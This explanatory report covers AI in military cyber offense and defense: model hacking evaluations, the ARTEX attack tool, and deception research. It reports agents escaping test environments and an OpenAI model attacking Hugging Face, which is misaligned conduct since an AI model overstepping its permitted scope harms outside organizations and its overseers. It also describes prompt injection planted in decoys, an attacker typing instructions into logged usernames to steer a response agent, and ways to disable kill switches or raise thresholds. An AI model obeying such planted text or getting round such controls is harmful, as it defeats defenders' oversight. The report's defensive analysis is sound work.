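The lack of a security team in AISI's test matters most for the Army's scenario. A model that experiments for fifteen hours, almost two working shifts, would probably set off alerts, and a good team might well have stopped it. But a model could try to be quieter if defenders were present, and AISI did not test whether the Astra models could avoid detection. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

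Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reported that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels, and neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Astra did much better than Sol but still failed most of the hard challenges. It also solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

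#### What an adversary could use in 2027

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who can use their models for hacking, so an adversary might have to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder reported that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on AISI's ranges. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's result by about mid-2027, the year in which the Army's scenario is set.

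That is a rough projection from a few tests. AISI cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. But its forecasts have tended to be too low. In November 2025 AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone, measured by how long human experts need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and the next models beat the new trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A government could also have private models that outsiders never test.

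### Real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what Booz Allen calls the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen also cites reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. It says AI can now do much of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. The firm sells cyber services to the US government and uses these cases to argue for developing AI faster for both attack and defense, so it has a reason to make them sound important.

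ARTEX's developer released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which an organization lets testers attack its systems to find weak points. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one. The FBI wrote that attackers mostly chose inexpensive models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly because these showed no visible safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing. The attackers could do a lot of damage without the most capable American models.

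By August at the latest, criminals and other attackers were using ARTEX against banks, governments, defense organizations and many others. In South Korea they stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack involved customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of companies' data. In its original alert, dated 13 November, the FBI reported that the attackers had accessed more than 2,250 connected customer accounts. The version in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, refers to "attempted sign-ins" instead, so the number of successful break-ins may have been much smaller.

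Most of the weaknesses ARTEX found were mundane, such as administrator passwords in the code of web pages and services that did not require a login. In one case, much like the adversary in the Army's scenario, it listed the Windows computers that were not running CrowdStrike's security software, presumably to attack those first. An unevenly modernized network like the Army's would probably have many such gaps. Security software did block some of ARTEX's attempts to reach the servers that control user accounts, and such software can usually act without waiting for a person.

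People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), which summarizes a later FBI notice. The bureau named no victims and did not say how many incidents there were, but it described a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks", according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet found 8,427 between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of those belong to researchers.

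#### The European Commission

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 26 October after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, which the Commission would not name. Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool as ARTEX, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026).

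The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other personnel systems for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused part of the disruption. It is unclear whether it took them offline before or after 26 October. If it waited for confirmation, the attackers had four days to work.

#### Easy to detect

On 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said the AI tools gave attackers no new abilities. The tools are quick, cheap and thorough, and they learn immediately from failed attempts, but they make so much noise on a network that defenders can easily detect them. The NCSC warned that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

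The FBI also found ARTEX noisy, but said its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. If both agencies are right, the alert stage works fairly well against today's tools, and the problems begin when people have to judge the alerts and approve a response. This fits Pugh's April request for agents that could respond to intrusions.

### Zero-days and chains of minor flaws

Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton leads the Pentagon's cyber defense command and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's shared networks. He said on 10 September that the number of zero-days had multiplied "by a factor of ten", according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). He did not give the period or the source of the count in the remarks DefenseScoop published.

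Some public numbers also suggest that people are finding flaws much faster than before. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on many servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Both numbers come from Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. They cannot confirm Stanton's figure, because Horne was counting flaws that already had a patch, which are no longer zero-days, and he gave no earlier number for comparison.

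Attackers do not seem to be using ten times as many zero-days either. Martin reported in the same article that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. By mid-September, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen no increase in zero-day use. In *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), he guessed that criminals do not bother with new flaws because years-old ones still get them in. At least one exception is a campaign that Google disrupted, which Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* calls the first with a zero-day exploit developed by AI.

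Unlike these criminals, a foreign military might save its zero-days for a war, so they would not appear in the statistics until then.

Stanton also said that AI makes it possible to combine flaws that seem insignificant on their own. For example, one web page might reveal employees' usernames, and a login form might allow unlimited guesses at their passwords. Any employee's account might then be able to open a file that contains an administrator's password. A security team that fixes the critical flaws first could leave all of these for later. Finding such a chain means trying many combinations that don't work, which an AI agent can do cheaply and without getting bored.

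The evidence for this claim is stronger. The FBI found that ARTEX greatly reduced the time attackers need to link one technique to the next, and the two Astra models built a complete attack on Zero Energy without a planted route.

### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) sets out Chismon's reasoning. An attacker's agent can easily tell whether an exploit worked, so it can keep trying until one does. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it succeeded. If it blocks an address and nothing happens afterward, it may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one.

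Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack usually sets the attacker back very little, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can do the same damage as an attack. Chismon therefore believes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which brings back the delay. He does not think AI agents are ready for organizations to rely on in defense, although the NCSC is developing some itself.

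The case for defenders starts with their ability to fix flaws before anyone attacks. They have access to their own systems, and often to the source code, and they can use the same models as attackers. A British official told Expert Insights that government teams were finding vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how Britain has also tried frontier models in its own cyber defense. By September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates. The NCSC said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

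Pugh acknowledged in August that people disagree about which side AI helps more. "I think it has to be more advantageous for defenders," he told Breaking Defense, adding that anyone who ignores AI's uses in defense is at a huge disadvantage. He seems to have meant this more as a goal for the Army than as a forecast. He gave no evidence that defenders are ahead, and he had an incentive to say AI defenses can work because he was asking for money for them.

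Both positions could be right. Chismon is mostly talking about responding to attacks in the next few years, while the optimists are mostly talking about finding and fixing flaws in the long run. Anthropic's researchers, who are among the optimists, expect a difficult transition first. If both positions are right, the Army set its scenario in the period when attackers are most likely to have the advantage.

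How quickly that period ends depends partly on whether defenders can safely automate some responses. Constantin reported that the FBI already recommends containing AI-driven attacks automatically. Chismon, however, wants a person to weigh each action. The FBI and Chismon may disagree less about small, easily undone steps, such as cutting off one laptop for an hour, than about shutting down a system that many people need.

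### Old networks

Finding a flaw does not help much if nobody can fix it. Stanton said that over the past three decades the military had "postponed and deferred" maintenance of its networks because it did not treat them as it treats weapons. He argued that everyone in the military understands that a tank has to be ready for use, and that cyber operators can no longer put off patches or upgrades. Horne has made a similar complaint about British organizations. The NCSC's *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find.

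After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A company whose systems are all in a modern cloud may be able to do this. But an Army unit may have to test a patch on several generations of equipment, and may be unable to switch off a communications system during an operation.

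Lt. Gen. Eubank said it is unrealistic to tell people to "patch faster." This is compatible with Stanton's point, because Eubank meant keeping up with AI during an attack, while Stanton meant maintenance that the military could have done years ago. The Army has to catch up on that old work while new patches arrive faster than ever. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch fixed. A unit may need a month to install the patch, while an attacker with a capable model may need much less time to write an exploit.

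## What defenses did the participants discuss, and how would they work?

After the exercise, officials described three kinds of defense to reporters: AI agents that both detect and respond to intrusions, ways to deceive an attacker's AI agents, and AI tools that find flaws in the Army's own systems. In August, Pugh also mentioned agents that audit the Army's network and its vendors.

Only AI-assisted flaw-finding has a large public record of real-world use. Automated response is fast in tests, but false alarms make it risky. In experiments published in 2026, deception stopped some attacking agents completely but barely hindered others.

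### From detection to response

Suppose an intruder has stolen a supply clerk's password and uses the clerk's laptop at 2 a.m. to connect to a server with personnel records. An AI agent could handle this in five steps:

1. A sensor, which is a small program on the laptop, records the login and the connection and sends both to a central database.
2. Detection software compares them with the clerk's usual behavior. The clerk has never used that server, so the software raises an alert.
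3. The agent looks for an innocent explanation, such as a night shift or a technician repairing the laptop.
4. If it finds none, it sends a command to the security program on the laptop, which blocks every connection except the one to the defenders.
5. The agent records what it did and why, so that an analyst can reconnect the laptop if the alert was false.

The Army already has much of what the first three steps require. It has added NimbusAI to Gabriel Nimbus, its central database for cyber defense. NimbusAI lets analysts search the data in ordinary language and flags likely threats. A soldier then decides how to respond.

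#### Panoptic Junction

Pugh wants to extend Panoptic Junction, a detection tool that Booz Allen Hamilton built for Army Cyber Command. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order*, the tool compares the military's records of how a computer system is set up with intelligence about current attackers, then lists the threats that matter most for that part of the network. Other AI functions then search the system's activity logs for signs of those threats.

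The developers adapted the tool to look for "living off the land", in which intruders use the same legitimate programs as administrators and so leave no malware to find. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into American critical infrastructure, works this way, and one of the two main test scenarios imitated the group.

The prototype detected 87% of malicious activity, according to *TechNet Augusta* (2025), an article in FedTech, a magazine from the technology seller CDW. Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, said that anything it missed was either an unsuccessful attack or behavior that "could be categorized as benign" (DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*). Those misses could still matter, because an attacker who fails once may try again, and living off the land is meant to look benign. Neither article gives a false-alarm rate, though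 reducing false alarms was one aim of the 12-month pilot that followed.

Panoptic Junction apparently could not yet respond to threats in August 2026. Pugh praised its threat detection that month but asked how the Army could "allow that to take action and actually do something", according to AFCEA.

#### Why acting is harder than detecting

Most alerts on a large network are harmless, so even an accurate detector is usually wrong when it flags something. Suppose 100 of 100,000 alerts are real attacks. A detector that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other alerts will produce 99 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about 9% of its flags will be correct. The table shows the results for other error rates.

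| Attacks caught | Harmless alerts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 87% | 1% | 87 | 999 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

The last column depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and only slightly on the detection rate, so Panoptic Junction's 87% figure is little help in judging whether the Army could safely let the system act.

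An analyst can read a false alarm in a few minutes. But an agent that isolated every flagged machine would, in the case shown in the first row, cut off about ten healthy machines for each one under attack. During a war, one of those healthy machines might be relaying a unit's messages. An attacker who learned what triggers the agent could also set it off deliberately.

The third step in the laptop example helps with this. If the agent's check for an innocent explanation were as accurate as the detector, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, it would leave about 98 real attacks and 10 false alarms. But the two would probably make some of the same mistakes, because they would read many of the same logs.

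The response itself can be very fast. In a test on Google's cloud, *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) connected an alarm on a decoy server to a program that controls access to data. Within about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to the decoy, the program refused the attacker's next request, even though the attacker held a valid access key. Another user's 100 requests all went through. But the alarm was unusually reliable because no honest user in the test had any reason to log in to the decoy.

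Ordinary security software already blocks some attacks without waiting for a person, as the FBI found with ARTEX. There is much less evidence about AI agents that choose the response. Eubank said in October that Army Cyber Command had let agents work on the Army's network after training them in an isolated test environment (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). He gave no figures on attacks the agents had found or stopped. Project Griffin, which is meant to supply agents that respond to attacks, had only just chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology by late October (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

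Old equipment makes it harder to respond to an attack. If a machine cannot run modern security software, defenders have to cut its connection from elsewhere on the network, which may disconnect other machines too. Panoptic Junction also depends on accurate records of each system, but the Army has changed its network piecemeal for decades, so some of those records are probably out of date.

The agents would be a target, because an intruder who took one over could use it to disconnect machines. Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's defensive cyber office, warned companies in August that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," Lawrence reported.

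### Deceiving attacking agents

Decoys avoid much of the false-alarm problem. If the Army sets up a server that nobody needs for work, almost anyone who connects to it is an intruder. Defenders have long used such decoy servers, called honeypots, against human attackers. They also plant fake passwords and access keys and watch for anyone who tries to use them.

Against an AI attacker, defenders can also plant misleading text in the replies it reads. Officials told Axios that the exercise covered how to lure and manipulate an adversary's agents and how to combine this with automated defenses. In August, Pugh raised the idea of using AI agents for deception alongside Panoptic Junction.

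#### Planted instructions

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, a system that hides instructions in a decoy's replies. This is a defensive use of prompt injection, in which a model follows commands contained in text it reads as data.

One Mantis decoy is a file server that lets anyone log in. When the attacking agent does, the server's reply includes text that a human would not see on the screen. In one version, the text leads the agent into an endless tree of fake folders with names such as "credentials_dump". In the other, it gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's own computer. The researchers tried this only in controlled experiments because hacking back raises legal and ethical problems.

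They tested Mantis on three easy practice targets, so that a failed attack would be due to the defense, not the difficulty of the target. They ran each combination of target, decoy and AI model ten times, and Mantis was more than 95% effective overall. Agents that entered the fake folders never turned back, even when a folder contained thousands more folders, which would have made a person suspicious.

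The attackers used 2024 models, such as GPT-4o. Developers have since trained models to resist prompt injection, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026). In July 2026, *AgentSnare*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, tested six kinds of fixed lure, including planted instructions and misleading files, on six newer models. On average, the lures affected less than a fifth of the attacker's first 20 steps.

#### Decoys that adapt

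Their own system, AgentSnare, invents the decoy as the attacker explores it. If the agent asks for a file that does not exist, a small AI model writes one that fits what the agent has already seen. Another program tracks every invented file and password to keep the decoy consistent. The researchers tested four attacking models against each of 15 web applications, with three attempts per pair. No attacker broke into a real application. About half of the attackers' actions were directed at the decoys, and 89.5% of the agents' reports of success relied on fake evidence.

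A similar idea worked much less well in October. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) placed an adaptive decoy next to a real database flaw. The decoy requested the API key to the attacking agent's own AI model, as if this were part of the break-in. It obtained a key in 9 of 48 runs, all involving just two of the eight agents. Agents using Claude models generally recognized the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Most of the agents also found the real flaw.

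Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, removed that choice. Before an attack, two AI agents read a web application's source code. One lists the places an attacker is most likely to try, and the other designs fake pages and passwords. If a visitor uses a fake password, opens a decoy page or attacks one of the listed places, a router sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attacker can break into the copy but gets only a fake secret.

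The table compares how often attackers succeeded against the real target in three of these studies.

| Study | Attacker | Without deception | With deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues (Mantis) | An automated version of PentestGPT, with two 2024 models | 56 of 60 | 7 of 180 |
| Wang and colleagues (AgentTrap) | Eight agents, each with two models | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
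| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, new targets | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The results against ARTEX are the most relevant to the Army because criminals and spies have used that tool in real attacks. In the first set of ARTEX tests, the router typically identified the attacker after six requests and 27 seconds. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX broke into the copy while the real application stayed safe. It also reported a fake secret as genuine in a quarter of them. Nine of the 40 defended runs in the fourth row were invalid, for example because ARTEX had used a forbidden web tool.

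The defense depended on ARTEX trying many things before it reached the flaw. The AI planner listed the real weak spot in only 22 of 39 applications, and in the others ARTEX's earlier attempts exposed it. A more selective attacker might have gone straight to the flaw. The router also never had to tell visitors apart in the experiment. On a real network, an attacker could change addresses and appear to be a new visitor. Roh and colleagues did not test whether simply blocking the visitor would have worked as well.

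Ghifiardi tried to separate the effect of deception from that of ordinary repairs. A test server leaked a real access key, and a small AI model used it to steal records in all 20 attempts. After Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model failed in all 20. Replacing the real key with a fake one added no measurable protection, since the model again failed in all 20 attempts, but it let the server identify the attacker and cut off access in 19 of them.

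This does not contradict Roh and colleagues, whose planner had no advance information about the flaw and so could not have fixed it. Deception is probably most useful for flaws that defenders don't know about or can't repair, and an army with old systems has many such flaws.

#### When attackers see through it

An attacker who expects decoys can often recognize them. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave two groups of agents the same models and tools but told only one group the signs of common honeypots. The uninformed agents identified 19% of the honeypots. The informed agents identified 97% and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Both groups saw much the same evidence, but the uninformed agents did not interpret it as deception.

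Cordeiro and colleagues also found that they could freeze one decoy, which imitates industrial equipment, without setting off its monitoring, and could make another report false data. These were well-known, freely available honeypots, and an agent might find a custom-built one harder to spot. Still, a foreign military preparing for war would probably give its agents this kind of advice.

Decoys may be useful even then. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional human testers. Those who knew there might be decoys made less progress, even when they could not reliably tell which systems were fake. It is unclear whether AI agents would also slow down.

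Decoys could also mislead the Army's own agents. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it instead and lost access. If the Army runs many agents on its network, contact with a decoy will be weaker evidence of an intruder. Ghifiardi recommends responses that defenders can easily undo, such as a 15-minute block.

A mixed network makes some kinds of deception easier. A decoy that looked like an old, badly configured machine would not stand out on it, and the uninformed agents in the *Rouxii* experiments recognized only 11% of the decoys that imitated industrial equipment. But Roh and colleagues' method requires the source code and a working copy of the application, and the Army may have neither for its oldest systems.

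### Finding and fixing flaws

The participants also discussed using AI to find flaws in the Army's systems before an adversary does. The most thorough public test of this is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues analyzed the results in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026).

Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Each team's system had to work for about 143 hours without human help, with a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI use. The organizers had hidden 63 flaws in real open-source programs for the systems to find. Most systems looked for flaws by combining fuzzing with AI models that read the code and wrote inputs to make the program crash. A model then wrote a patch. The system rebuilt the program, checked that the input no longer crashed it and usually ran the program's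 own tests.

The systems also found 25 flaws that the organizers had not planted, and they patched 12 of them. AI models were especially useful on programs that reject most random inputs early, such as those that accept only files with a complicated format.

Patches could pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the hidden flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and had experts review the 53 patches that passed. The experts found 20 of them wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop could run. One made an image program draw the wrong colors along edges. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but about 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong.

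These numbers come from models that are well over a year old, and newer ones are much better at coding. But automatic tests can still miss a change in behavior. An old Army program may have very few tests, so a bad patch could go unnoticed until someone needed the feature it broke.

Reliability also affected the ranking. Several systems stopped working partway through the final, two of them probably because one large program filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. All seven teams later published their code. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that it was largely unusable for anyone else because it relied on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. After they adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, it found 10 previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects, three of them serious.

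This defense has far more evidence from real use than the others. Mythos Preview and Codex Security alone have helped find or fix thousands of serious flaws.

Installing the patches is the hard part, which is why Eubank objected to telling people to "patch faster". If, hypothetically, it took 30 days to find a flaw and write a patch, and another 30 to test and install it across the Army, using AI to cut the first part to a day would still leave a total of 31 days. In the U.S. Army's account of the exercise, Eubank distinguished between human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed". AI that writes patches does little to increase organizational speed.

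Eubank concluded that AI needs some freedom to act in defense, according to Breaking Defense. Isolating a machine or diverting an attacker can give defenders time while a flaw remains unfixed. On the oldest systems, these may be the only options. The contest covered C and Java programs with available source code, which the Army may not have for its oldest systems. A model that works without source code, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, might still find the flaw, so defenders would at least know which machine to protect.

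### Auditing the network and its vendors

In August Pugh presented agentic audits, which he called "purple teams", as one of three projects that came out of the exercise. In security testing, a red team attacks a network, a blue team defends it, and a purple team combines the two so that each can learn from the other.

An auditing agent would list the machines in an area it had permission to test and try to break into them. The defenders would check which attempts had set off an alert, fix the weaknesses and have the agent try again. Human teams can do this only occasionally, but agents could repeat it every time the network changed. Pugh also wants to assess the security of the Army's vendors this way, though they would presumably have to consent first.

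There is strong evidence that agents can do the attacking part of an audit. The two OpenAI models that took over AISI's Zero Energy range found routes its builders had overlooked, which is what an audit is meant to do. ARTEX began as a tool for legitimate testing, as did seven of the eight agents in the AgentTrap study.

But finding one way in is easier than reliably describing a whole network. In the tests by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX reported fake secrets as real in 20 runs in which it had not broken into anything. An auditing agent that made such mistakes would waste the defenders' time and could set off the Army's own decoys.

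The Army's known tools for this are more modest. FedTech reported in 2025 that the command's red teams were getting GHOSTCREW, which predicts routes of attack and recommends what to do, while people make the final decision. Another tool, AI Flow, uses the results of past Army security tests to assess how far a system follows "zero trust", the principle that a network should check every request as if an intruder were already inside. Its developers tried it on the Army's food management system, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence*. AI Flow saves people from repeating paperwork, but it cannot find a weakness that the original tests missed.

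The Army's mixed network is a good reason to want such audits, since defenders can't protect a server they've forgotten. The mix also makes audits riskier, because some old equipment crashes when it receives unexpected data. An agent might have to passively monitor such machines, or test a copy if the Army has one.

The agent also has to stay within the area it has permission to test. By August, several AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. In one case, an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An Army official called the attack a "reality check", according to Lawrence. Even an agent that stayed within those limits would produce a list of unrepaired weaknesses at the Army and its suppliers, and the Army would have to guard that list as carefully as the network.

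## What has the Army bought and built since?

By early December 2026, the Army had publicly chosen companies for only one project that came out of the exercise. In a $2.6 million pilot, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and World Wide Technology (WWT), a technology services company, are to work on AI agents that respond to cyberattacks automatically. There is no public sign that their tools have reached a unit.

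Army Cyber Command has moved faster on its own. Since April, a team of about ten people there has built AI agents, some of which already work on the Army's network. But no published account connects the team to the exercise.

### From 19 notes to three projects

Lt. Gen. Eubank told reporters that he wrote down 19 things during the exercise, "and none of them are a product". Breaking Defense reported that he thought changes to the workforce and the organization's structure mattered as much as technology.

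Pugh's office made its own list. He told Breaking Defense in August that the exercise had produced 17 to 20 capabilities or efforts worth the Army's attention. Eubank's 19 notes fall within that range, but the Army has published neither list, so it is hard to tell how much they overlap.

Pugh narrowed his list to three projects and grouped them under Project ARDS, which some reporters call ARDCS or ARDIS:

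- Project Griffin is looking for AI agents that can respond to attacks as well as detect them.
- The second project covers deception and probably also Panoptic Junction, the detection tool that Booz Allen Hamilton built.
- The third would use AI agents to audit the security of the Army's network and its vendors.

Reports differ on the second project. Breaking Defense says it is about deception agents, and Pugh did not elaborate on what they would do. A day earlier, according to AFCEA, he told a conference audience that the second area was Panoptic Junction. He asked how the Army could let that tool act on the threats it finds, and then how it could use deception agents. AFCEA's longer quotation suggests that he put both in one project and that Breaking Defense reported only half of it. If so, the project would overlap with Griffin, since both projects would let software respond to an attack.

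The boundary became even less clear in October, when Pugh said in a statement about the Griffin awards that the Army would adopt tools to "detect, divert and deceive threat actors". Griffin may therefore now include some deception too.

In August Pugh said only that the three projects were "at varying stages". Panoptic Junction had a head start because the tool already existed. Al Mollenkopf, Army Cyber Command's science adviser, was in charge of that work. The Army does not seem to have announced a contract for deception agents or for audits.

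Pugh wants everyone who can remove obstacles to gather in one room for a monthly update on each project. He thinks this will keep newer priorities from displacing the work.

### How IRON should work

On 20 August the Army asked companies for proposals under Project Griffin. It wanted a system called IRON, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, to sit between the software that detects attacks and the tools that can stop them. IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, an article on a site that follows intelligence contracts, reprints part of the request. IRON would work roughly like this:

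1. It collects security alerts from many sources, almost as soon as they appear.
2. It looks at the context of each alert to separate real threats from false alarms.
3. If suspicious behavior passes a set threshold, it works out which response the Army's policies allow.
4. It sends a command to a "policy enforcement point", which is a tool that can carry out the response.
5. It opens or updates a service ticket, the kind of record technicians use to track a problem, so that the Army has a complete history of what IRON did.

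Lawrence reported that the enforcement points include security tools such as Tychon, which manages computers on a network, and Microsoft Defender, an antivirus program. IRON therefore does not need its own way to block attacks. It also must use open standards to exchange data with other programs, which should make it easier for the Army to replace one part without replacing the rest.

IRON has seven kinds of commands, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. The request also mentions isolating a computer, which is presumably another of the seven. A temporary block ends by itself and a technician can reconnect an isolated computer, but a bad patch is much harder to reverse. Removing it reopens the flaw it fixed, and it may already have damaged data.

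The Army also asked that administrators be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that determine how strongly IRON responds. A "master kill switch" must stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function must reverse commands the agents have already sent to an enforcement point.

#### An invented incident

Suppose an intruder gets into a planner's computer at an Army depot in the middle of the night. The administrators have set IRON to open a ticket at 50% confidence, block an outside address for an hour at 80% and isolate a computer at 95%. The incident and these thresholds are made up.

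| Time | What IRON learns | Confidence in an attack | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:10 | A program on the planner's computer is reading stored passwords | 60% | Opens a ticket |
| 03:11 | The computer contacts an address that attackers have used before | 85% | Blocks the address for an hour |
| 03:13 | The planner's account logs in to a server it has never used | 96% | Tells Microsoft Defender to isolate the computer |

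The intruder loses access to the computer within three minutes. But the intruder had named the password-reading program after the depot's real backup software, so IRON now finds what looks like the same program on 40 other computers. It isolates two of them and queues the other 38.

A technician on the night shift sees the tickets, recognizes the backup software and uses the kill switch, which stops the 38 pending actions. The technician then uses the undo function to reconnect the two healthy computers and leaves the planner's computer isolated.

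The kill switch could not have helped if IRON had isolated all 40 computers in the first second. IRON has to delay its more drastic actions long enough for a person to notice them, which also gives a real intruder more time. The Army seems to have had some such delay in mind, since it wrote of pending actions at higher levels.

The undo function can reconnect a computer, but it cannot deliver the messages the computer missed or restore lost work.

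The thresholds are useful only if IRON's confidence ratings are accurate, meaning that about 95 of every 100 alerts it rates at 95% should be real attacks. The Army could check this by running IRON on old alerts whose causes it already knows. It would have to repeat the check whenever a company updated the AI model, and even a good result might not hold for a new kind of attack.

### Token costs

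Wayne Sok, the Army product manager, warned companies in August about pilots that look great but come with "an inflated cost at the end". He asked them to help the Army keep token costs down.

A pilot can be misleading about what a full system would cost. Suppose an agent reads 20,000 tokens of logs to investigate one alert and writes 1,000 tokens in reply. At Anthropic's April price for Mythos Preview, this would cost about 63 cents. A pilot that investigated 1,000 alerts a day would use about $228,000 worth of tokens a year. If the Army extended the system to its whole network and had a million alerts a day, it would pay about $228 million a year.

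Mythos Preview was expensive, and the Army would have had trouble buying it anyway. But with any model priced by the token, processing a thousand times as many alerts will cost about a thousand times as much. An adversary could also raise the bill by triggering many harmless alerts.

One solution is to let ordinary software dismiss most alerts and send only the doubtful ones to an AI model. If 1% of the million alerts in this example reached the model, the cost would fall to about $2.3 million a year, still close to the value of the whole Griffin pilot. The software would have to be good at recognizing attacks, because the model would never see the alerts that the software dismissed.

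The Army could also run models on its own computers and avoid paying for each token. But it would need a lot of chips, and Eubank said in August that "we're never going to have" enough computing power.

### Agents as targets

Sok also asked for help using agents without increasing the Army's "attack surface", the places where an attacker can try to get in. IRON would need permission to send commands to security tools across the network, so the passwords or keys it uses would be very valuable to an intruder.

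An attacker might not need to steal them. IRON has to read alerts and logs, and some of the text in these comes from outsiders. For example, logs usually record the username typed in a failed login, and an attacker could type an instruction to the AI model instead of a name. Mantis, the decoy system from 2024, used the same trick against attacking agents. If the trick worked on IRON, the attacker might be able to make it ignore an intrusion or cut off healthy machines.

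The Army wants IRON to follow zero trust, so the tools that receive its commands should check that each one is legitimate. This would help against forged commands, but it would help less if an attacker manipulated IRON itself into sending a command that its permissions allow.

The safety controls also need protection. An intruder who took over the kill switch could turn off IRON's strongest responses just before an attack. Secretly raising the thresholds could have much the same effect, and the Army might take longer to notice. The service tickets would reveal this only if the intruder could not edit them.

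Sok pointed out that nobody had intended the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, and asked the audience to imagine what an adversary might do on purpose.

### The competition and the awards

Companies had one week, until 27 August, to submit short descriptions of their solutions. Pugh had said he did not want to keep the request open for months. The Army planned the competition in three phases and reserved the right to limit the second-phase pitches to seven companies.

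The Army received more than 100 submissions. It cut these to ten companies and then to two, Pugh said on 12 October, according to DefenseScoop. Ten is more than the limit of seven, so the Army either chose not to apply the limit or made a first shortlist before the pitches. Pugh said the Army would announce the two winners on Friday, 16 October.

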